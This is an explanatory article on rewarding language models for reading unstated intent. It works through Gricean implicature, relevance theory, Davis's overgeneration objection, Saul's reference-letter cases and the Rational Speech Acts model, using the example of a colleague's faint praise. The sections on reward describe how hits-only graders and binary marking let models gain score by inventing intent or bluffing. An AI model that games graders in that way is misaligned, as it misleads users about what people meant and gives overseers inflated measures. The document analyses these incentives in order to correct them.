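# Rewarding models for reading unstated intent without rewarding invented intent

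## Unstated intent and the two ways of getting it wrong

Unstated intent is what a speaker means or wants without putting it into words. Literal meaning is what the words mean by the conventions of the language alone. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026), a test of how language models interpret questions, gives the example of a timid house guest who asks a host sitting beside an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The question is literally about the host's comfort, but the guest most likely wants the window shut. Pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how context contributes to meaning, deals with such cases.

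People talk to AI assistants in the same indirect way. These assistants run on language models, which are programs trained on a large body of text to produce more text. A model has to infer what a person means from their words and the context. It can fail by answering the literal question when the person meant more, or by finding a meaning the person didn't intend. Developers who train a model to be less literal can easily make it over-read, because the simplest way to reward it for finding unstated intent also rewards it for inventing intent.

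### One reply in two conversations

Dana gives a talk and asks a colleague, Lee, "What did you think of my talk?" Lee answers, "The slides were very clear." Lee could have praised the argument but didn't, so Lee plausibly has reservations about the content. If Dana had instead asked only whether the slides were readable, the same reply would answer the question completely, and Lee would mean nothing more by it.

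A third reading, "Lee is jealous of Dana," might be true, since colleagues are sometimes jealous of each other, but nothing in the words or in either context gives Dana a reason to believe it. A reading without such support is invented, even if it turns out to be correct.

Ordinary readers do draw the kind of conclusion that context A invites. Holtgraves and Robinson (2020), in *Emoji can facilitate recognition of conveyed indirect meaning*, showed 76 undergraduates short exchanges. In one, Nick asks Paul, "What did you think of my presentation?" and Paul replies, "It's hard to give a good presentation." The students then judged whether "I didn't like your presentation" was a reasonable interpretation. When someone asked for an opinion, as Nick did, and the reply was text alone, the students accepted the negative reading on 82% of trials. Adding a grimacing emoji raised that to 87%. The experimenters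 supplied the reading, so the 82% measures agreement with a suggestion, and the students still rejected it on nearly one trial in five. Lee also gives a real compliment, while Paul only makes an excuse, so "plausibly has reservations" is about as strong a conclusion as the evidence allows.

Brain-imaging research uses a closely similar contrast between contexts. In *Individual Differences in Indirect Speech Act Processing Found Outside the Language Network*, Bendtz, Ericsson and colleagues (2022) played recorded dialogues in which one reply followed either of two questions. "She is not so used to Asian seasoning" is a plain explanation when Emilia has asked Magnus why his girlfriend dislikes Japanese food, but it gently breaks bad news when Emilia has asked whether the girlfriend liked her vegan noodles. This design is typical of work on indirect speech, according to the review *Theory of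 Mind and the brain substrates*. The words stay fixed, so any difference in interpretation has to come from the context. The design suits language models equally well, because a model that reads Lee's reply the same way in both contexts is not using the context.

Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, added an unsupported reading to the answer options. In one of their 24 scenarios, somebody asks Betsy how their friend Alex's performance at a talent show went, and Betsy says, "Alex sang a song." The options include an implied reading (the performance was dull), a literal one (Alex sang a song) and an unsupported one ("Betsy is in love with Alex"). The unsupported reading is offered with all five versions of Betsy's reply and is always wrong. In one version, Betsy says, "Alex performed really well," and the literal reading is correct.

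### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections

Missed intent is answering the literal meaning when the speaker meant more. Invented intent is attributing to someone a meaning, wish or motive that the available evidence does not support. Signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer picks a signal out of noise, has names for these two errors and for the two ways of being right.

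| | The model attributes a hidden meaning | The model attributes none |
|---|---|---|
| **Lee meant more (context A)** | Hit: "Lee probably has reservations about the content." | Miss: "Lee liked the slides." |
| **Lee meant only the words (context B)** | False alarm: "Lee is hinting that the content was weak." | Correct rejection: "Lee found the slides readable." |

The jealousy reading shows why one has to fill in this table for each attribution rather than for each conversation. Suppose that in context A a model answers, "Lee is jealous." The model has made two errors, because it missed the reservations and invented a motive. Counting by conversation would still record a hit, because there was a hidden meaning and the model attributed something hidden.

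Neither kind of error is informative alone. A model that always reads literally raises no false alarms, and a model that finds a hint in every remark misses very little, but neither can tell context A from context B. To catch the over-reader, a tester needs null items, which are examples like context B in which the speaker means nothing beyond the literal meaning. Without null items, the lower row of the table stays empty, and a model that finds hints everywhere appears skilled.

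Recent tests have found both errors. In *PILAPS* (2026), a benchmark in English and Chinese, over-literal answers were the largest category of errors in 31 of 32 combinations of model and language. On the purpose-built items, they made up about 79% of the errors in English and about 66% in Chinese. These percentages don't measure how often the models made errors.

Arai and Ren found that models tended to make the opposite error, reading in too much intent. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" Human annotators took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks for the volume to come down. Annotators took this as a request about the volume, while a model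 interpreted it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music. An apology is compatible with the scene, but the parent's sheepishness is not enough evidence for it. The two sets of results do not conflict. Each item in *DRInQ* comes with five readings, and most of the wrong ones are hidden meanings that would fit some other situation, so a model that correctly rejects the literal reading can still over-read in several ways.

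### Meanings, goals and motives

"Intent" covers at least three things that a model may attribute to a person, and the evidence for each is different.

One kind of unstated intent is a meaning that the speaker wants the hearer to recognize, which the philosopher Paul Grice named an implicature. If Lee in context A hopes that Dana will infer the criticism without hearing it outright, and Dana misses it and goes home happy, then Lee has failed to communicate it. Speakers who want such a meaning recognized tend to signal it by giving a reply that conspicuously doesn't address the question or, as Holtgraves found in earlier work, by opening with "well."

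Another is the goal behind a request or a message. Suppose Dana shows Lee's reply to an assistant and asks for help writing back. Dana may want to draw out honest criticism before giving the talk again, or may only want to thank Lee. Dana has not mentioned the goal but is not hiding it, so the assistant can ask. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied a similar goal in six openly available models. Each test message ended in the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." An opening line showed whether the sender was proud of the thing and wanted recognition, or wanted blunt criticism. Three of the models respected the wish for recognition only 57–65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. The other three did so 82–93% of the time. Kwon could still read the sender's goal almost perfectly from the internal activity of all six, so a reply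 that misses a person's goal does not prove that the model failed to infer it.

The last is a motive, a person's reason for speaking or acting, which they may not want the hearer to recognize. Lee may have stuck to the slides out of kindness. Bendtz and colleagues built their indirect replies around this motive, with the speaker rephrasing something hurtful to save the other person's face. Lee may also have wanted to avoid an argument, or may really be jealous. The reply sounds the same in each case, and a speaker with something to hide chooses words that do not give it away. A denial settles little, because Lee would deny being jealous whether or not it was true. A mistake about motive also tends to do more harm. Wrongly telling Dana that Lee is jealous may damage a friendship, whereas wrongly telling Dana that Lee has reservations leads Dana to reread the talk.

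One answer can mix supported inference with invention. In "Lee had doubts about the content and kept quiet about them out of jealousy," the doubts are a supported inference but the jealousy is invented, and a single score for the whole sentence cannot separate the two.

### How reward trains a model

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a large collection of text. In post-training, developers train it to answer questions helpfully. Much of post-training uses reward, a number that training pushes the model to increase. The grader is the person, model or program that scores the output.

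Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at replies like Lee's. The developer gives it the exchange from context A and asks what Lee meant. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and draws among them partly by chance, so the same prompt yields a different answer on each run. The developer samples several: that Lee liked the slides, that Lee probably has reservations, that Lee is jealous, that one cannot tell. The grader gives each a score. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine its output, so that answers with high scores become more probable and answers with low scores less so. It repeats this over many prompts. This is reinforcement learning, and the quantity it tries to raise is the expected reward:

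expected reward = sum over possible answers of (probability of the answer × its score)

The procedure has access only to the score, so if "Lee is jealous" scores well for any reason, the model will produce more answers like it.

For a mathematics problem the grader can be a short program that compares the result with a known solution. Nobody has an answer key for what Lee had in mind, so developers often turn to preference pairs. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many thousands of such choices to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a number *r*. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

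1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%. Developers fit the reward model so that these chances match the choices people made, then use it to grade answers in reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In some versions, another AI model chooses the preferred answer instead of a person.

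*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that a reward model trained on their choices learns the same preference. For example, an annotator might compare "Lee may have reservations, though the reply alone doesn't settle it" with "Lee found the argument weak and was too polite to say so." The bolder answer sounds more perceptive, and the annotator has no facts about Lee to check it against.

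### A reward that counts only hits

Suppose the grader awards one point when an answer names a hidden meaning that the speaker really had, and nothing otherwise. In context A, "Lee has reservations" earns the point. In context B there is no hidden meaning, so every answer earns zero, whether the model reports the plain meaning or accuses Lee of a veiled insult. Because wrong guesses lose no points, a model that always attributes a hidden meaning never scores worse than one that can tell the two contexts apart, and in doubtful cases it will sometimes score better. The problem is worse with long answers, which can include several guesses at once. "Lee has reservations, may resent Dana, and is probably after a favour" earns the full point for the reservations and loses nothing for the other two claims.

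The same incentive exists for factual questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compared models to students who bluff in an exam that gives no marks for a blank. They proved that under such marking "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

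The argument carries over to intent with two changes. First, Context B does have a right answer, which is that Lee meant nothing more. If the grader gives a point for that answer, a model that invents an intent loses the point. Ordinary right-or-wrong marking therefore restrains over-reading if the training set contains enough null items, though it still gives the model no reason to call a remark unclear. Second, a grader can look up a date but usually cannot look up what Lee was thinking, so a fluent invention has a fair chance of being marked correct.

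How much a model guesses depends on the reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes the standard scheme for short factual questions, which gives one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or admitting uncertainty. The researchers gave the point to honest uncertainty as well. The model they trained, Qwen3-8B, had rarely declined a question before. Afterwards it declined 55.2% of the questions in one test, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, though the total number it got right fell slightly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect from a moderate, adjustable credit for "I don't know." Both experiments used questions with a known answer, so the grader could check whether a guess was correct.

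## What entitles a hearer to an implicature

To judge whether Lee meant "The slides were very clear" as a criticism, Dana has only the words, the question that prompted them and some knowledge of how people talk. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gave the most influential account of when this evidence is enough. Roughly, a hearer may attribute an implicature when the speaker's words would make no sense as a helpful contribution without it.

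### Grice's maxims

Conversation is usually a joint activity with a purpose that both sides recognize, even if they are only chatting. Grice proposed that people therefore expect each other to say what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point, which he called the cooperative principle. He grouped more specific rules, called maxims, under four headings.

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
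- **Quality:** try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, and be orderly.

Grice noted that other rules, such as "Be polite," can also produce unstated meanings. The same expectations apply outside language. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. People learn these habits in childhood, but Grice wanted to show that they are also reasonable. He suggested that anyone who wants to exchange information or influence others has an interest in conversations that are useful only if people broadly cooperate. He was not certain he could show this. If he was right, Dana has good grounds to expect a cooperative answer from Lee, and can draw conclusions when an answer seems to fall short.

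A speaker can fail to follow a maxim in several ways. A liar breaks one quietly and misleads the hearer. Someone who says "My lips are sealed" openly declines to cooperate. Sometimes two maxims clash. In one of Grice's examples, a person planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." The reply is too vague to be useful, but a speaker who didn't know the town could not be more precise without guessing. The speaker therefore implicates that they don't know which town the friend lives in.

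A speaker can also flout a maxim, breaking it so blatantly that the hearer looks for a reason. Grice imagined a teacher writing a reference for a pupil, Mr X, who is seeking a philosophy job. The letter says only that Mr X has excellent English and has attended tutorials regularly. The teacher knows Mr X's work and knows that the reader wants to hear about it. A teacher who didn't want to cooperate would not have written at all. The best explanation for the letter is that the teacher thinks Mr X is no good at philosophy but is reluctant to put it in writing.

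From such cases Grice drew a general definition. A speaker who says one thing, *p*, conversationally implicates another, *q*, if:

- the hearer may presume that the speaker is following the maxims, or at least the cooperative principle;
- the speaker's words fit that presumption only if the speaker believes *q*;
- the speaker thinks that the hearer can work this out, and expects the hearer to realize as much.

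The hearer works out an implicature from the literal meaning, the maxims, the context and background knowledge. The speaker and hearer must both have this information, and each must know or assume that the other has it. Dana therefore can't base an implicature on a fact if Lee is unaware that Dana knows it.

### Working out Lee's reply

In context A, Dana asked what Lee thought of the talk. Lee's reply is a mild version of the teacher's letter, and Dana can reason about it as follows.

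1. Lee said that the slides were very clear.
2. Lee answered willingly, so Dana has no reason to think that Lee is refusing to cooperate.
3. Dana asked about the whole talk, but Lee mentioned only the slides.
4. Lee heard the talk, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the omission. Reservations that Lee is too polite to state would explain it.
5. Lee can expect Dana to see this, and did nothing to prevent it, such as adding "and so was the argument."
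6. Lee therefore implicates having reservations about the rest of the talk.

In context B, Dana asked only whether the slides were readable. Lee's reply gives all the information Dana wanted, so there is no omission to explain and no reason to infer anything beyond the literal meaning.

The same reasoning does not lead to the conclusion that Lee is jealous, even in context A. Lee's reply can be cooperative even if Lee isn't jealous, and Lee could hardly expect Dana to infer jealousy from a remark about slides.

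The weakest inference is from Lee's omission to Lee's reservations. Strictly, the definition requires that Lee's reply make sense only if Lee has reservations, but the reply would also make sense if Lee had arrived late or knew too little about the subject to judge the argument. Grice allowed for this. When several explanations would each make the speaker cooperative, he took the implicature to be that one or another of them is true, and the list may be open-ended. Dana can conclude that something kept Lee from praising the content, and that reservations are a likely explanation. Dana can't work out from the six steps which part of the argument Lee disliked, or how much.

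### Calculability and cancellation

People usually grasp an implicature at once. Grice required only that an argument could replace this intuition, a property known as calculability. His example of a stranded motorist easily meets this requirement. The motorist says, "I am out of petrol," and a passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell.

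Márton and Bárány, in *Exhaustiveness, Normativity, and Communicative Responsibilities*, discuss the philosopher Jennifer Saul's example of a failed implicature. A referee has a low opinion of a student called Charla but is hopeless at writing negative references, and produces a glowing one. The referee is convinced that the letter will still convey the low opinion. No reader could work out that opinion, however sincerely the referee meant to convey it, because nothing in the letter would alert them to it.

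Cancellation means withdrawing an implicature by adding words or context, without contradicting what was said. The passer-by can add that the garage is closed at this hour. Lee can say, "The slides were very clear, and the argument was even better." Context can also cancel an implicature without extra words, as Dana's narrower question does in context B.

An entailment, by contrast, must be true if the statement is true, and a speaker cannot withdraw it in this way. Blome-Tillmann's *Conversational Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)* gives the example "John is a bachelor, but he is married." The second half contradicts the first, because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. Some words also carry a suggestion by convention. "Marie is poor, but she's honest" suggests that poor people are not usually honest, and a speaker who then says that poor people usually are honest sounds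 confused. The hearer gets that suggestion from the word "but" without needing to work it out from the maxims.

The cancellation test has exceptions. If an official asks, "Are you or your spouse 65 or older or blind?" and someone answers, "I am 67," the answer conveys "yes" and also entails it. Blome-Tillmann therefore restricts the test to implicatures that are not also entailments.

Almost any unrelated claim would pass the cancellation test. Lee could say, "The slides were very clear, and I'm not at all jealous of you," without contradiction, but that doesn't show that Lee's original reply implicated jealousy. A hearer can use cancellation to rule out an entailment, but needs other evidence that the speaker meant anything extra.

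### Relevance theory

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson replaced all the maxims with a single principle of relevance. They define a statement as more relevant the more it improves the hearer's knowledge and the less effort it takes to process. Wayne Davis's *Implicature* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts their example of a doctor who could truthfully tell a patient any of three things: "You are ill," "You have the flu," or "You have the flu or 29 is the square root of 843." The plain statement about flu is the most relevant because it gives the patient more information than "You are ill," and the arithmetic would only add effort.

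According to Sperber and Wilson, a hearer may presume that a remark is worth processing and that it is the most relevant one the speaker was able and willing to make. The hearer follows the path of least effort and stops at the first interpretation that meets this expectation. In context B, Dana can stop at the literal meaning. In context A, the literal meaning leaves most of Dana's question unanswered, so Dana goes on to infer the reservations and stops there, well before inferring jealousy. Lee's tact is compatible with the presumption, which only covers what a speaker is willing to say.

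This rule gives a hearer a reason to stop interpreting, which would help prevent over-reading if anyone could apply it precisely. But critics point out, and Sperber and Wilson accept, that relevance in their sense cannot be measured, because there is no unit of mental effort and no way to count improvements in knowledge. A hearer therefore cannot use the theory to show that Dana should stop at "reservations" rather than at "strong reservations."

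The theories also have different aims. Relevance theorists study the mental process by which hearers interpret a remark, and have objected that Grice's account is psychologically unrealistic. *What is said and psychological reality* (Saul, 2002) argues that this objection fails if Grice wanted a notion of what is said that both speaker and audience can get wrong. Entitlement is similar, because a hearer can follow a natural train of thought to a conclusion that the evidence does not justify.

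### Davis's objection

Davis argued in a 1998 book that Grice's steps lead to far more implicatures than a hearer should attribute to a speaker, a problem known as overgeneration. He also sets out the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so its account of the dispute comes from one of the parties. His main example is "Some athletes smoke," which people often use to convey that not all athletes do.

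1. The usual derivation begins with the speaker's choice of "some" when the stronger word "all" was available. A cooperative speaker who could truthfully have said "all" would have said it. The speaker did nothing to block this line of thought, and so implicates that not all athletes smoke.
2. "All athletes smoke" is only one of countless relevant statements that are stronger than what the speaker said. "Several athletes smoke" and "13% of all athletes smoke" are others.
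3. A hearer can put any of these in place of "All athletes smoke" and repeat the derivation word for word.
4. One such derivation concludes that it is false that several athletes smoke. Speakers rarely if ever mean that when they say "Some athletes smoke."
5. The same form of reasoning therefore produces implicatures that nobody intended along with ones that people do intend. The fact that a hearer can derive a meaning in this way is not evidence that the speaker meant it.

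Davis thinks the derivation of "not all" seems convincing only because people already know it gives the right answer. The maxim of Quantity can also lead to different kinds of conclusion from similar remarks. In the example about France, the vague reply conveys that the speaker doesn't know the town. By the same logic, "Some athletes smoke" should convey that the speaker doesn't know whether all athletes do. Sometimes it does, but the hearer can't work out when from the maxim alone.

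The same problem arises with Lee's reply. Lee didn't mention Dana's delivery, the length of the talk or the jokes, so Dana could use the same six steps to conclude that Lee found the delivery dull, thought the talk was too long and disliked the jokes. Each derivation would be as tidy as the one that concludes Lee had reservations about the content.

Extra assumptions make the problem worse. According to *Literal Meaning*, a book by the philosopher François Recanati, someone who says "I am French" might, given enough background, implicate that kangaroos have tails, because the chain of inference can be any length and use any number of background assumptions. If Dana assumes that colleagues who praise only the slides are usually envious, then Lee's remark seems to implicate even jealousy. Grice's account partly guards against this because it requires both people to share the background, and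 Lee presumably doesn't share that assumption about envy. But the requirement doesn't rule out the inference that the delivery was dull or the talk was long, since Lee and Dana were both there.

### Replies to the objection

Blome-Tillmann replies that Davis is wrong to expect the maxims to predict what a speaker implicates. On this view, they were meant only to provide a criterion, which is that every genuine conversational implicature can be reconstructed with their help, so it does no harm if they can also be used to derive things the speaker didn't implicate. Davis answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a criterion that keeps giving false positives isn't useful. Blome-Tillmann's reply may be right about Grice, but it doesn't help Dana, because reconstructing what Lee meant requires already knowing it, and Dana is trying to find it out.

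Some linguists limit which alternatives count. Laurence Horn observed that "all," "most," "many" and "some" form a scale, and that a speaker who uses a weaker word usually implicates that the stronger ones don't apply. Stephen Levinson noted that such scales tend to consist of common single words, which excludes "13% of all athletes." It doesn't exclude "several," which is also a common single word, and Davis suspects the difference may simply be a matter of convention. The proposal also covers only fixed sets of words, and there is no standard scale of things one might praise about a talk.

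Patrick Rysiew offers a more promising reply, which is to weaken the definition. The hearer asks what the speaker is likely to believe, rather than what the speaker has to believe, and looks for the best explanation of the remark. Davis objects that a speaker can implicate something even when the evidence makes it no more likely than other readings. This doesn't show that a hearer could justifiably attribute such a meaning, though it may be true of what speakers mean. Davis also objects that the maxims often don't supply the best explanation, which is a good reason to compare explanations instead of accepting the first one that fits.

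Davis describes the evidence a hearer can use for such a comparison. In one of his examples, a truck driver in a blizzard reports to his dispatcher, "The weather's lovely." Irony is a familiar device, and the dispatcher may remember this driver using it before or notice his tone of voice. But if he rarely speaks figuratively in his reports, she has reason to take him literally. The assumption that he is cooperating is one piece of evidence among several.

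The same kind of evidence favours some readings of Lee's reply over others. People often use faint praise to convey a poor opinion, and Dana had asked for an overall opinion. Dana may also know that Lee is normally generous with compliments. This evidence suggests that Lee had reservations about the talk, but not specifically that Lee thought it was too long. Probabilistic models of interpretation quantify such comparisons.

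Saul (2001), in *Wayne A. Davis, Implicature*, disagreed with Davis's overall view but thought the problems Davis raised should worry anyone who follows Grice. Despite these problems, Dana can still use the six steps to find candidate meanings and to see why context B suggests none, but needs further evidence to choose among the candidates.

### What speakers try to convey and what they make available

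Davis holds that a speaker implicates whatever the speaker means by saying something else. In one of his examples, Carl says, "I feel sick," and Diane replies, "A flying saucer is nearby." Diane believes the saucer has doctors on board who could help. Carl has no way of guessing this, but Davis holds that she may still have implicated it.

Saul (2002), in *Speaker Meaning, What is Said, and What is Implicated*, rejects that result because she thinks that speakers lack total authority over what they implicate. She separates three things that usually coincide:

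- An **utterer-implicature** is what the speaker tries to implicate. The speaker thinks that the hearer will need to assume it in order to make sense of the remark.
- An **audience-implicature** is what the hearer takes the speaker to implicate.
- A **conversational implicature** is what the hearer really does need to assume in order to see the speaker as cooperative, whether or not the hearer notices. The speaker must also think that the hearer can work it out.

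Saul shows how they come apart with a series of reference letters, each of which might convey that a candidate is a poor philosopher.

| Candidate and letter | Does the writer try to convey it? | Do the readers take it that way? | Is it a conversational implicature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fred.** The writer thinks Fred is a poor philosopher and says only that he types well, expecting a philosophy department to take the hint. Fred is in fact applying for a job as a typist. | Yes | No | No |
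| **Felix.** The writer thinks Felix is an excellent philosopher but believes he wants a job as a typist, and so praises only his typing and punctuality. A philosophy department reads the letter. | No | Yes | No |
| **Wesley.** The writer gives Wesley's main virtues as a philosopher as punctuality, attractive fonts and an encyclopaedic knowledge of illegal drugs. The department reads too quickly and hires him. | Yes | No | Yes |

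Fred's employers did nothing wrong. They wanted to know whether he could type, and the letter contained the answer. Wesley's department could and should have understood the warning, so if it complains later, the writer can fairly reply that the message was available. Saul considers conversational implicature a useful notion because a speaker who implicates something has done enough to make it available, even if the hearer misses it. Bianchi (2013) similarly holds in *Writing letters in the age of Grice* that an intended meaning the addressee misses still counts as an implicature if the speaker made the intention available, but an inference the speaker didn't intend does not.

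Felix's case shows that a hearer can have good reason to believe a speaker implicated something when the speaker did not. The department mistakenly concluded that Felix's referee meant the letter as a criticism; the referee had no idea that anyone would read it that way. But the conclusion was reasonable on the evidence the department had, since a referee who admired a candidate for a philosophy job would normally mention philosophy.

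Márton and Bárány accept that implicature depends partly on what people ought to infer, but they think Saul leaves it unclear when a hearer ought to infer anything. In another of Saul's cases, a hiring committee has heard a false rumour that a referee always writes pointless letters, so it doesn't look for a hidden message. Saul concludes that the referee has failed to implicate one. Márton and Bárány ask about a reader who tosses a coin to decide whether to treat the referee as cooperative. That reader seems to be at fault, but Saul's account doesn't explain how the reader differs from the committee.

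Márton and Bárány suggest that what entitles a hearer to an implicature is common ground, meaning what the participants mutually take for granted about who is talking to whom and why. Their example is a letter about a man called Cecil. The writer thinks that Cecil wants a philosophy job and hints that he is no good by praising his punctuality and his reliable use of the space bar after commas. Cecil is actually applying to be a secretary. His prospective employers also conclude that the writer thinks he is no good, because they find such basic skills hardly worth mentioning, but they match the writer's intention only by coincidence. Saul's conditions all seem to hold, yet Márton and Bárány deny that the writer implicated anything, because writer and readers were never engaged in the same exchange. By this standard, Dana is entitled to the implicature in context A because Dana and Lee both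 know that Dana asked about the whole talk.

### When the speaker denies it

Suppose that in context A Dana asks, "So you didn't like the argument?" and Lee sincerely answers, "I loved it. You'd been worrying about the slides all week, so I thought you were asking about those." Lee is now in the same position as Felix's referee. Lee never expected Dana to find a criticism in the reply, so there was no implicature. Dana should stop attributing one to Lee, who knows best what Lee was trying to convey, but Dana's inference was still reasonable at the time.

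Now suppose that Lee did mean to criticize the argument and gives the same answer. What a speaker says can be true even when what the speaker implicates is false, so Lee can deny the criticism without taking back the comment about the slides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people hint instead of speaking plainly partly for this deniability, and also out of politeness or a wish to mislead without lying. On Saul's account, Lee's false denial doesn't undo the implicature, because Lee had expected Dana to work it out. But Dana can't tell from the answer alone whether the denial is true.

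Speakers sometimes reveal things they hope nobody will notice. Saul describes a referee who likes a student named Roland but thinks he is a terrible philosopher. The referee writes a long letter that lists Roland's courses and topics without judging his work. A careful reader would see what the omission means, but the referee hopes that the detail will impress a busy committee and that they will offer Roland the job. Grice's three conditions seem to hold, although the referee wants the committee to believe that Roland is a good philosopher. Saul leaves open whether this is an implicature. Either way, a careful committee can conclude that the referee has a low opinion of Roland's philosophy, but not that the referee wanted to tell them so.

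A hearer may also be right about what a speaker means and still have no reason to believe it. When a prosecutor asks a defendant whether he was in the bank on the day of a robbery, the defendant might answer, "I took my mother to the hospital that day." He implicates that he was not in the bank. The prosecutor can be confident that he means this and still suspect that he robbed the bank.

Lee's denial is only weak evidence that Lee meant no criticism, because a tactful colleague who did mean it would also deny it to avoid conflict. Dana can accurately tell a friend that the reply sounded like faint praise and that Lee says it wasn't. If Dana repeats the reply without the question, the friend cannot tell whether it sounded like faint praise.

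## How strongly words support an intention

Grice's reasoning can give Dana several candidate meanings for Lee's reply, but not a measure of how much to believe each one. The Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model gives each candidate a probability. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) introduced the model, and *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) reviewed the research that followed. RSA replaces Grice's maxims with the single assumption that speakers tend to choose the words that will help the listener most. The listener can then work backwards by asking how likely the speaker would have been to say these words if each candidate were true.

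### Two listeners and a speaker

The formulas below follow *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021). The vertical bar means "given," and ∝ means "is proportional to." Dividing each result by the sum of all the results gives probabilities.

The calculation starts from an imaginary literal listener, who knows what the words mean and how likely things were beforehand:

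L₀(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) × P(s)

Here *u* is an utterance and *s* is a state, one of the ways things might be. L₀(s | u) is the probability the literal listener gives to *s* after hearing *u*. The term ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if *u* is true in *s* and 0 if it is false. P(s) is the prior, the probability of *s* before anyone speaks. The literal listener rules out every state in which the utterance is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the others the same.

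The speaker knows the true state and chooses among several utterances by considering their effect on the literal listener:

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

S₁(u | s) is the probability that the speaker says *u* when the state is *s*. C(u) is the cost of *u*, such as the effort of saying a longer sentence. α (alpha), often called rationality, sets how consistently the speaker picks the most useful utterance. "Log" is the natural logarithm, and "exp" is its inverse, the exponential function. If C(u) is 0 for every utterance and α is 1, the formula reduces to S₁(u | s) ∝ L₀(s | u). The speaker then chooses each utterance in proportion to the probability that the literal listener, on hearing it, would assign to the true state.

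The pragmatic listener reasons about this speaker:

L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) × P(s)

L₁(s | u) is the probability that the pragmatic listener assigns to *s* after hearing *u*. The listener calculates it with Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence.

Scontras and colleagues show that three of Grice's maxims reappear in the speaker's formula. The speaker never chooses a false utterance (Quality) and prefers utterances that are more informative because they are true in fewer states (Quantity) and that take less effort to produce (Manner).

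### "Some" and "all"

*Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) uses the example of Laura, whose company has received three letters. She reports by phone that some of the letters have cheques inside. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that at least one letter has a cheque, so the two possible states are "all" and "some but not all." Laura can say "some," which is literally true in both states, or "all." Each state has a prior of 0.5, α is 1 and both words have zero utterance cost.

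1. On hearing "some," the literal listener gives each state a probability of 0.5. On hearing "all," the literal listener is certain that all the letters have cheques.
2. If all the letters have cheques, the weights for Laura's two options are 0.5 for "some" and 1 for "all." She says "some" with probability 0.5 / 1.5, or 1/3.
3. If not all the letters have cheques, "all" would be false, so she says "some" with probability 1.
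4. The pragmatic listener multiplies these probabilities by the priors. The weight for "not all" is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the weight for "all" is 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.167.
5. The probability of "not all" is therefore 0.5 / 0.667 = **0.75**.

Now suppose that letters to this company nearly always contain cheques, and both listeners start with a prior of 0.9 that all three do. On hearing "some," the literal listener gives "all" a probability of 0.9, so when all the letters have cheques, Laura's message is nearly as clear if she uses the weaker word. In that case she says "some" with probability 0.9 / 1.9, or about 0.47. The weights are 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for "not all" and 0.9 × 0.47 = 0.43 for "all," so the probability of "not all" is about 0.19. If only the pragmatic listener used the prior of 0.9 and the literal listener kept equal priors, that probability would be 0.25.

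Laura's choice of "some" is still evidence here, since it raises the probability of "not all" from 0.10 to 0.19. Scontras and colleagues point out that a listener in the model can draw an implicature and still think it is probably false. According to *Wonky worlds* (Degen, Tessler and Goodman, 2015), human listeners give "not all" a probability much higher than 0.19 in such cases.

To separate what the words contribute from what the listener already believed, we can compare how likely the speaker is to say them under each interpretation. Laura is certain to say "some" if "not all" is true, but has only a 1/3 probability of saying it if "all" is true, a ratio of 3 to 1. If the listener initially thought the two were equally likely, hearing "some" raises the probability of "not all" to 0.75. If the ratio were 1 to 1, the words would give the listener no reason to change their mind.

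Lee's reply has the same structure. In context A, "The slides were very clear" corresponds to "some," because Lee could say it with or without reservations, and "The whole talk was excellent" corresponds to "all." With equal priors and the same assumptions, the probability that Lee has reservations is again 0.75. For jealousy the ratio is probably close to 1, because a colleague who wasn't jealous would be about as likely to give this reply. The reply then barely changes the probability that Lee is jealous.

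### When the speaker may not know

If Laura hasn't opened every letter, she has to judge each word by its average usefulness over all the states she thinks possible. "All" would be false in one of them, and the formula gives a false statement an infinite penalty because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. She therefore says "some" whether or not all the letters have cheques.

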